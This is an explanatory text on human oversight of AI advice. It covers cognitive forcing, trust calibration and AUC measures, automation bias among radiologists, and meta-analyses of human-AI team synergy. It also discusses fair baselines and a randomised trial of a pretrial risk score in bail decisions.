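Half the participants in the heart-sound experiment had to classify each recording before they saw the advice. Designers call this *cognitive forcing*, because it makes people think about the case before they can defer to the AI. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people reject bad advice, but it made no difference to accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, the people who judged first were less accurate, at 52.1% compared with 64.6% for the others. That gap could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval based on the published figures runs from about −2 to 27 points.

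The idea had looked more promising in an online experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The results for these three forms of cognitive forcing didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them.

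| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

On meals where the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without AI still did much better. Overall accuracy and stated trust hardly differed between the two ways of showing advice, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the improvement. People who said they trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong advice but not more of its right advice, so higher trust in this experiment was mostly a sign of over-reliance.

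Judging a case before seeing the AI's opinion can lower clinicians' scores when the AI is good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US clinicians to consult a version of GPT-4 either before or after working through a case. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85% and the others 82%, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so deferring to it was usually sensible, and the trial doesn't show which order is safer when the AI fails.

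Clinicians in the trial who made their own judgement first then pasted it into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the clinicians' answers had influenced it, so a second opinion requested this way may only repeat the first.

### How to calculate calibration

To calculate calibration, researchers need people to express trust in the same units as reliability. They can ask for the probability that each output is right, then compare the answers with the results. The simplest measure is the difference between the averages:

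trust gap = average estimated chance of being right − share of outputs that are right

A positive gap means overtrust and a negative one means distrust. But overtrust in some outputs can cancel out distrust in others. The *expected calibration error* avoids this by sorting the outputs into bands by the person's estimate, such as 80% to 90%, and comparing estimate and result within each band:

calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of outputs in the band × |average estimate − share right|)

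Neither measure shows whether a person can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers can test this by calculating how often the person gives a right output a higher estimate than a wrong one, as the rater study did with Sonnet's stated confidence. This is the *area under the curve* (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and ties count as half.

Suppose four people each judge 100 outputs, of which 80 are right.

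| | Elena | Farid | Grace | Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 80% for all 100 | 96% for 50, 64% for 50 | 100% for 50, 60% for 50 | 76% for 50, 44% for 50 |
| Outputs that are right | 80 | 48 and 32 | 40 and 40 | 48 and 32 |
| Trust gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 points |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 20 points | 20 points |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Errors among the 50 least trusted outputs | 10 | 18 | 10 | 18 |

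Elena's average trust is exactly right, and her calibration error is zero, but she can't tell which outputs are wrong. If she can check only 50, she has to pick at random, and her sample will include about 10 of the 20 errors. Hugo underestimates the AI throughout but ranks the outputs as well as Farid does, so the 50 he trusts least contain 18 of the errors. Telling Hugo how accurate the AI is would correct his estimates. Elena already knows this and needs better evidence about individual outputs.

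The AUC therefore matters more than average trust for overseers who have to find errors. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes the similar point that people using AI in high-stakes settings need to recognise when the system is reliable and adapt to it. Calibration still matters for deciding how much to check in total, and without it Hugo might waste time on outputs that are fine.

### What people think language models know

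*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports calibration error and AUC for people who judged a language model's answers. The 301 participants saw questions with the model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see those probabilities.

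| Model and questions | AUC, model's confidence | AUC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the *discrimination gap*. The participants were only slightly better than Elena at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right. There was also a *calibration gap*, meaning that people's estimates were further from the actual accuracy than the models' confidence was. For GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was about 29 percentage points, mostly because they overestimated the model.

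Some of that overestimate comes from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and participants had no particular reason to expect such a hard set. The models are also old, and people may overestimate newer ones less. But a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily reduce the discrimination gap, because people would still have to work out which of its answers were wrong.

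In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People gave lower estimates when the model wrote that it was "not sure", so they understood expressions of doubt. They gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

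The better estimates didn't lead to better decisions. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. They could better tell which answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to correct them. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Better estimates could still be valuable in a job where doubtful answers go to a specialist.

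### Experience weakens automation bias

Experts might do better because they can check the AI against their own knowledge. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA.

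| Experience | Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, were right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the AI's suggestion was wrong. All three groups did about equally well when it was right. If the experts had only been more suspicious of the AI, they should have rejected more correct suggestions too, so they were probably better at spotting the wrong ones. Even so, they gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

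The radiologists rated every mammogram with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. Some of these may have been hard cases. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated and made far more errors than systems in clinical use. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes readings without AI. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in 23% when the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% in both cases. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so a small effect on the experts could have gone undetected.

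An AI can also mislead experienced readers by marking nothing. Sánchez describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Training in how AI works doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes either. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six written cases with help from a language model. One group received advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the group that received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

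## One hundred and six experiments: the team against the human alone and the AI alone

To apply both standards from the heart-sound study, researchers need to score the human alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases. A team shows augmentation if it beats the human alone, and synergy if it beats both the human alone and the AI alone.

Suppose unaided doctors are right 70% of the time, an AI 85%, and doctors with the AI 80%. Augmentation, the team's score minus the unaided doctors', is +10 points. Synergy, the team's score minus the better of the two solo scores, is −5. A hospital whose doctors now work unaided would become more accurate by adding the AI, but a hospital that could let the AI decide alone would lose five points by adding the doctor. A study that leaves out the AI-alone score would report only the ten-point gain.

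Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 in 74 papers. Many of these experiments tested several kinds of help or used several measures, which gave 370 results to combine.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g:

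g = *J* × (team's mean score − baseline's mean score) ÷ *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small experiments. A *g* of −0.23 means the team scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below the baseline. That is 2.3 points if people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, and 4.6 points if the standard deviation is 20. A larger *g* therefore doesn't always mean a larger change in accuracy.

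| Team compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of the two, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better of the two, human stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of the two, AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

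On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the team did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gain over people alone may be somewhat overestimated, because the analysis found signs that experiments showing such a gain were more likely to get published. It found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Teams did significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, and their interval includes zero, so they don't establish synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each made the whole decision,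 and the human then had the final say.

The results differed even more depending on whether the human or the AI was stronger. One research team ran the same experiment on several tasks, keeping the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

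With the fake hotel reviews, people scored 14 points higher with the AI than alone, but four points below the AI alone. With the birds, the team beat both the people alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the mammography experiment, in which the most experienced radiologists rejected bad suggestions most often. The hotel reviews may also have a simpler explanation. People who are right 55% of the time are close to guessing, so they have little to add to the AI however well they judge its advice.

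These averages are a poor forecast for any particular workplace. About 98% of the variation between the results came from something other than sampling error, and the factors the analysis examined explain only part of that variation. The AI systems are also old, and most were not generative AI.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the experiments usually gave participants no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included a condition with such feedback.

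| Condition | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The difference is clearest where the AI explained its answers, plausibly because feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. But the bottom row contains only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for twelve other features of the studies, one at a time.

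If feedback helps, many of these experiments underestimate what a team could achieve with practice. They may still reflect jobs where nobody tells reviewers what they missed. Planted errors could provide the feedback, as they do for airport screeners.

### Newer AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with AI agents doing the searching, reading and data extraction. By October 2026 the agents had found 420 papers that compared people with and without generative AI. People did better with it (g = 0.53), but the team again did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others didn't measure the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the eight experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues flagged as outliers.

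The checks on the agents' work were small. The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI reviewed another 30. The second AI agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after a full reading, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to appear long after the models they tested.

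Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the 2024 analysis contained only three such experiments, with a g of 0.22 and an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

Recent medical trials mostly show the same ordering, with doctors using AI scoring above unaided doctors and below the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians with ordinary resources scored 75%, the two groups with AI scored 82% and 85%, and the AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the groups with AI was not statistically significant.

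Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 doctors difficult written cases of kidney disease. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time, and doctors who saw suggestions from GPT-5 were right 57.5% of the time. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. When a doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the doctor adopted the right answer in 85 of 178 cases (48%). Bad advice led doctors to change a right first answer to a wrong one in only 1 of 69 cases.

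The team sometimes beats both the human alone and the AI alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), a review of many such studies, Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude more cautiously that clinicians with AI did not always beat the AI alone in studies that measured both. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of ratings were high for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 64.6% for texts by physicians alone and 53.3% for texts by the AI alone. Writing explanations is a creation task, so this result fits the earlier split. But the joint texts were also second drafts, and a physician revising another physician's text might have produced some of the same improvement.

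Outside medicine, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to maths, physics and moral reasoning questions. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, and people who could talk to GPT-4o beat both. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was right only 39% of the time, raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 points. People improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. Both models are old. A conversation also gives an AI several attempts at a question, so a single attempt may understate what it could do alone.

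### A better score with fewer errors corrected

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians on questions about skin disease. Each physician answered, saw an AI's answer with links to its sources, and could then change the first answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. According to the published counts, the AI was right in 171 of the 215 decisions that physicians first got wrong and 473 of the 521 that they first got right, for a total of 644 out of 736, or 87.5%.

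| | First answer right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| All 736 decisions | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |
| AI right (644) | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| AI wrong (92) | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

Augmentation is therefore about +12 points and synergy about −5. The physicians corrected 31 of the AI's 92 errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases that the AI got right. Before seeing the AI's answers, they had answered 48 of those 92 cases correctly, so their accuracy on the AI's errors fell by 18 points, although their overall accuracy rose by 12.

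The links to sources seem to have played a part in this. When physicians were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Physicians may also have judged a source supportive because they already found the AI's answer convincing, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

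### What makes a baseline fair

The three scores are comparable only if they come from the same cases, or from random samples of the same kind of case. The people in the human-alone group should be as skilled as those in the team and have the same time and information. In the kidney trial, Bentegeac and colleagues assigned doctors at random, which normally makes the groups similar in skill. Yet before they saw any advice, doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. They may have put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could change, or the groups may have differed by chance. With AI, their accuracy was 32 percentage points higher than on their own first answers and 20 points higher than the other group's. The second figure is the fairer estimate of augmentation because the doctors without AI knew that their first answer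 was final.

The human, the AI and the team may also have different information. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors question simulated patients. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 62.3% of consultations without the AI and 74.6% with it. But the doctors without AI couldn't look anything up, as they could in a clinic, so the 12-point gain may overstate what the tool would add to ordinary practice. An AI-alone score is also hard to define here, because the AI's only information was the doctor's conversation with the patient, which depended on how well the doctor asked questions. A fair test of the AI alone would have to let it question the patient itself.

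The AI alone should also be tested at its best setting. A yes-or-no classifier needs a sensible threshold, and a language model needs a good prompt and the same sources as the team. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians worked with the open model Llama 4 Scout, although GPT-5 scored 93% with the same search system on a larger set of the questions. Comparing the team with Llama shows whether the physicians improved on the AI they had, but a hospital deciding whether to employ the team at all should compare it with the best AI it could use.

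Even fair baselines apply only to the questions in the test. Adding participants doesn't correct for questions that happen to suit the team, and some experiments in the 2024 analysis used as few as 15 images. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which teams beat both the humans and the AI on law-school admission questions. When they treated the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, they could no longer conclude that the team would beat both on new questions of that kind. The finding did hold for two tasks about judging the sentiment of reviews. Baselines are even harder to establish for live decisions such as bail, because some outcomes never become known.

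### The better of two noisy scores

Measuring synergy has another problem, even when every baseline is fair. Suppose the human alone, the AI alone and the team all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each measured score has a standard error of 4 points, about what 100 independent answers would give. True synergy is zero, but the researcher compares the team with whichever of the other two scored higher, and that score is usually above 80% by chance.

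The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is 80% in expectation. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard error σ, the expected gap is 2σ ÷ √π, so

expected higher score = 80 + σ ÷ √π = 80 + 4 ÷ 1.77 = 82.3%

The team therefore appears to fall 2.3 points short, even though it is exactly as good as the human alone and the AI alone. The bias is largest when the human and the AI are equally good, and it almost disappears when one is clearly better, because chance then rarely changes which one scores higher.

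| True gap between human and AI | Bias against the team |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.3 points |
| 4 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 points | 0.1 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues used the side with the higher average score as the baseline, so their −0.23 includes some of this bias, though probably not much. If the noise comes from differences between people, the bias in units of g is about 1 ÷ √(π*n*), where *n* is the number of people each score is based on. The bias alone would produce −0.23 only if human and AI were equally good in every experiment and each score came from only about six people. It also can't explain why teams fell furthest behind when the AI was the stronger side.

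Researchers can avoid the bias by using half the cases to find out whether the human or the AI does better alone, and the other half to compare the better one with the team. They can also report separately how the team differs from the human and from the AI.

### Combining the answers by formula

A tougher rival for the team is a formula that combines separate human and AI answers without letting either see the other's. If both give probabilities, a common version adds up their log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no:

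combined log-odds = constant + *w*₁ × human's log-odds + *w*₂ × AI's log-odds

Researchers estimate the constant and the two weights from cases with known answers. If the formula beats both the human and the AI, each has information the other lacks. If a team that discusses the cases then scores below the formula, it had that information but used it badly.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) combined separate diagnoses from physicians and five language models, and the results were more accurate than those of physicians or models alone. Some of these groups contained several physicians, though, and would cost more than one doctor with an AI. Combining independent judgements statistically does not reliably produce synergy, although Berger and colleagues describe synergy as well documented in such cases. In the rater study by Shi and colleagues, rules that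 picked either the human's or the AI's answer gained almost nothing, far less than the oracle. A weighted formula can use small differences in confidence that such rules ignore, but only if the confidence ratings help predict who is right.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the formula beat the AI, but the radiologists gained nothing from using the AI themselves. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of two kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. They saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's estimates, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. In one version, 33 radiologists read the X-rays of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart.

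The AI had an AUC of 0.85 (chance is 0.5), which was better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's estimates with estimates radiologists had made without seeing them reached 0.88. But when radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own closer to the AI's and were no more accurate on average. They were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the AI wasn't given. Accuracy here means closeness to the average opinion of five chest specialists.

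Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who updates their beliefs correctly, and found two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the best-fitting model, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, while correct updating would give each a weight of 1. This mistake alone would have wasted some of the AI's information without making any radiologist perform worse.

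The harm came from the second mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 20% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the probability at 50%. The AI's estimate is also 50%. If that estimate is based on something else in the image, it is strong new evidence. The shadow multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, and the AI's estimate multiplies them by four again, which gives a probability of 80%. If the AI's estimate is based only on the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the probability should stay at 50%. A radiologist who assumes independence but gives the AI a weight of 0.26 multiplies the odds by 4^0.26 = 1.43 and ends up at 59%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

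The second mistake can even move people's estimates in the wrong direction. In this example, an AI estimate of 30% is above the 20% base rate, so someone who assumes independence raises their own estimate. But the AI would usually give a higher figure for an image with the same suspicious shadow, so 30% may be a reason to doubt that the shadow matters. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that about 22% of assessments were of this kind, and in these the AI's help made the radiologists less accurate. It also made them less accurate when the AI's prediction was uncertain, but more accurate when the AI gave a confident prediction that nothing was wrong. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

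Telling these radiologists to trust the AI more would correct only the first mistake. Based on how the radiologists behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases would be best handled by either the AI alone or a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. For lung opacities, radiologists would handle at most 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. The AI came from a 2019 research project and was given only the X-ray, so the best split would probably differ with a newer system.

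### When a team below the AI may be worth having

Many people who work on medical AI reject synergy as the standard. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) argues that the practical test is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, a standard that also fits rules requiring human oversight. This comparison is reasonable where the law forbids letting the AI decide alone, but it does not show whether the human check improves on the AI's output.

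Vaccaro and colleagues give a stronger reason to include people. Even if an AI is more accurate on average, it may occasionally make a disastrous mistake, and people may be worth including if they prevent enough of those. The following numbers are invented.

| Per 10,000 cases | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 490 | 690 |
| Severe errors | 10 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 93.1% |

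The team makes 200 more ordinary errors and six fewer severe ones than the AI alone. Leaving aside the time people spend, the team is worth having if a severe error is more than 33 times as bad as an ordinary one. To justify using the team on this basis, an organisation has to define severe errors in advance, decide how much worse they are, and count them separately for the AI alone and the team. The team's count must include severe errors that people introduce.

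Ordinary trials are usually too small for this. Even with 10,000 different patients in each group, a split of 10 to 4 or wider would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Planting severe errors gives a more precise correction rate. If reviewers correct 120 of 200, the 95% interval is about 53% to 67%, although they might correct fewer when such errors are rare. The organisation also has to show that people correct the severe errors specifically. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians corrected only a third of the AI's errors overall, and even a high overall rate wouldn't be enough if the severe errors were also the most convincing.

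Accountability is a different kind of reason, because someone may want a person to answer for a decision even if that person makes it slightly less accurate. Accuracy scores measure how much accuracy is lost, which was about 20 points in the kidney trial's written cases, but not whether the loss is worth accepting. An organisation that gives this reason should also test whether the person really makes the decision, because a reviewer who would have approved a different recommendation too can take the blame but had little influence on the outcome. It can measure how often reviewers reject planted errors, check whether they have the time and authority to do so, and measure, as in the farming trial, how far their choices change when the AI recommends something else.

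## Bail and child-welfare decisions: comparisons when some outcomes are never seen

Suppose a court wants to know whether a judge or an algorithm is better at deciding which arrestees to release before trial. The court learns that a release was a mistake if the person then commits a crime, but nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because the judge's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

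In an invented example, a judge releases 700 of 1,000 arrestees, and 140 of those released offend. An algorithm would have detained 200 of the 700, including 60 of the offenders, and released 200 of the 300 people the judge detained. The court's records contain all of this, but not how many of the 300 would have offended if released. The table gives two possibilities, both based on the assumption that the algorithm is no better than chance at telling which of these 300 would have offended.

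| | 20% of the detained would have offended | 80% would have offended |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right to release | 560 | 560 |
| Judge right to detain | 60 | 240 |
| **Judge's accuracy** | 62% | 80% |
| Algorithm right about people the judge released | 480 | 480 |
| Algorithm right about people the judge detained | 180 | 120 |
| **Algorithm's accuracy** | 66% | 60% |

The algorithm is better in the first column and the judge is better in the second, yet the court's records would be identical.

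Judges often know things that the data don't contain, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring this makes evaluations misleading. A court would be ignoring it if it assumed that detained people would have behaved like released people with similar records. For example, if a judge detains someone because of a threat described in the police report, that person is probably more dangerous than a released person with the same criminal history.

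*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes other approaches. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, lenient judges release people whom strict judges would have detained, which reveals some of the missing outcomes. Other researchers assume that cases of a kind that several decision-makers consistently reject would have turned out badly. This assumes that people who agree are right, which is part of what the evaluation should test. The problem remains unsolved in general, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still obtains only a range of possible answers unless it assumes that the recorded data account for which outcomes are missing.

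### A trial that hid the scores in half the cases

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a randomised trial to avoid some of these assumptions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or to require cash bail. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system based on age and criminal history. It scores the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent one, and a further formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The PSA is much simpler than current AI, but the trial's method works for any kind of advice.

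A computer calculated the PSA for every case, and the judge saw it in a randomly chosen half. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

| | Scores hidden (943 cases) | Scores shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
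| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly differed. But the judge agreed with the PSA 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0), so the scores influenced who had to pay.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge sets cash bail, the defendant may or may not pay it. Some people in Dane County paid and went free, so cash bail is not the same as detention. The missing outcome is therefore what people given cash bail would have done if they had been given a signature bond instead.

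### What randomisation reveals

The judge can err in two ways, by giving a signature bond to someone who then offends (a missed offence) or by requiring cash bail from someone who wouldn't have offended on a signature bond (unnecessary bail). The court can count missed offences but not cases of unnecessary bail.

With the scores hidden, 211 of the 705 people on signature bonds committed a new crime and 494 didn't. Nobody knows what the 238 people given bail would have done on a signature bond. The judge's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 52% (494 of 943), if none of them would have committed a new crime, to 78%, if all of them would have.

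Randomisation doesn't narrow this range much, but it does reveal how the error rate *changed* when the judge saw the scores. The argument has four steps:

1. Chance alone decided who was in each group, so the share of people who wouldn't offend on a signature bond is the same in both, apart from sampling error.
2. In each group, these people either got a signature bond, which the court can see, or unnecessary bail, which it can't.
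3. If the visible share is higher in one group, the invisible share must be lower by the same amount.
4. Adding the change in missed offences, which the court can count, gives the change in the total error rate.

In symbols, with S for the share of all cases in which someone got a signature bond and didn't offend, and U for the share with unnecessary bail:

S(shown) + U(shown) = S(hidden) + U(hidden)

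U(shown) − U(hidden) = S(hidden) − S(shown)

For new crimes, S was 52.4% with the scores hidden and 53.1% with them shown. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by an estimated 0.7 points, although its rate in each group is unknown. Missed offences also fell, from 22.4% to 21.3%, so the total error rate fell by about 1.7 points.

The next table gives the same calculation for all three outcomes, using counts from Imai's slides, also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025).

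| Outcome | Missed offences | Unnecessary bail | Total error rate | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.2 points | +0.6 | +0.8 | −6.6 to +8.1 |
| New crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −9.0 to +5.5 |
| New violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 | −3.0 to +7.0 |

None of the changes is statistically significant, whatever the relative weight of the two kinds of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for arrestees' characteristics and also found no significant improvement. But the intervals are wide enough to include a useful benefit or a real harm. A trial with groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a change in the error rate only if the change is at least about 10 percentage points.

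A change that large was unlikely from the start. If the scores only moved the judge towards the PSA's recommendation, they changed about 5.6% of decisions, and the error rate can't have changed by more than that.

### The assumptions behind the calculation

The calculation requires random assignment, with some chance of either condition in every case. It also requires that the scores affect arrestees' behaviour only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues give an example of how this second requirement could fail: a judge tells an arrestee about the recommendation, which might change how the arrestee behaves. Defence lawyers in this trial also saw the scores and could have told their clients.

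Supervision is a more serious concern. The PSA's recommendation included a level of supervision, and the judge could also order monitoring or drug testing, which the analysis leaves out. If the judge followed the supervision advice, some people on signature bonds may have behaved differently because they were monitored more closely. The two groups would then no longer be comparable in the way the calculation requires them to be.

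The last assumption is that the scores in one case don't influence decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible. But a judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases might learn what it usually recommends and apply the same reasoning when it is hidden, which would make the scores' effect look smaller than it is.

### The algorithm alone

The trial had no group in which the PSA made the decision. Researchers can still set upper and lower limits on the PSA's accuracy relative to the judge's, because its recommendation is on record for every case. When the PSA and the judge agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison.

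In the group with hidden scores, the judge gave a signature bond in 195 cases where the PSA recommended cash bail. The court knows how these people behaved. Only 36 of all 705 people on signature bonds committed a violent crime, so at most 36 of these 195 did. Judged by violent crime, the PSA was therefore right in at most 36 of these cases and the judge in at least 159, a difference of at least 123.

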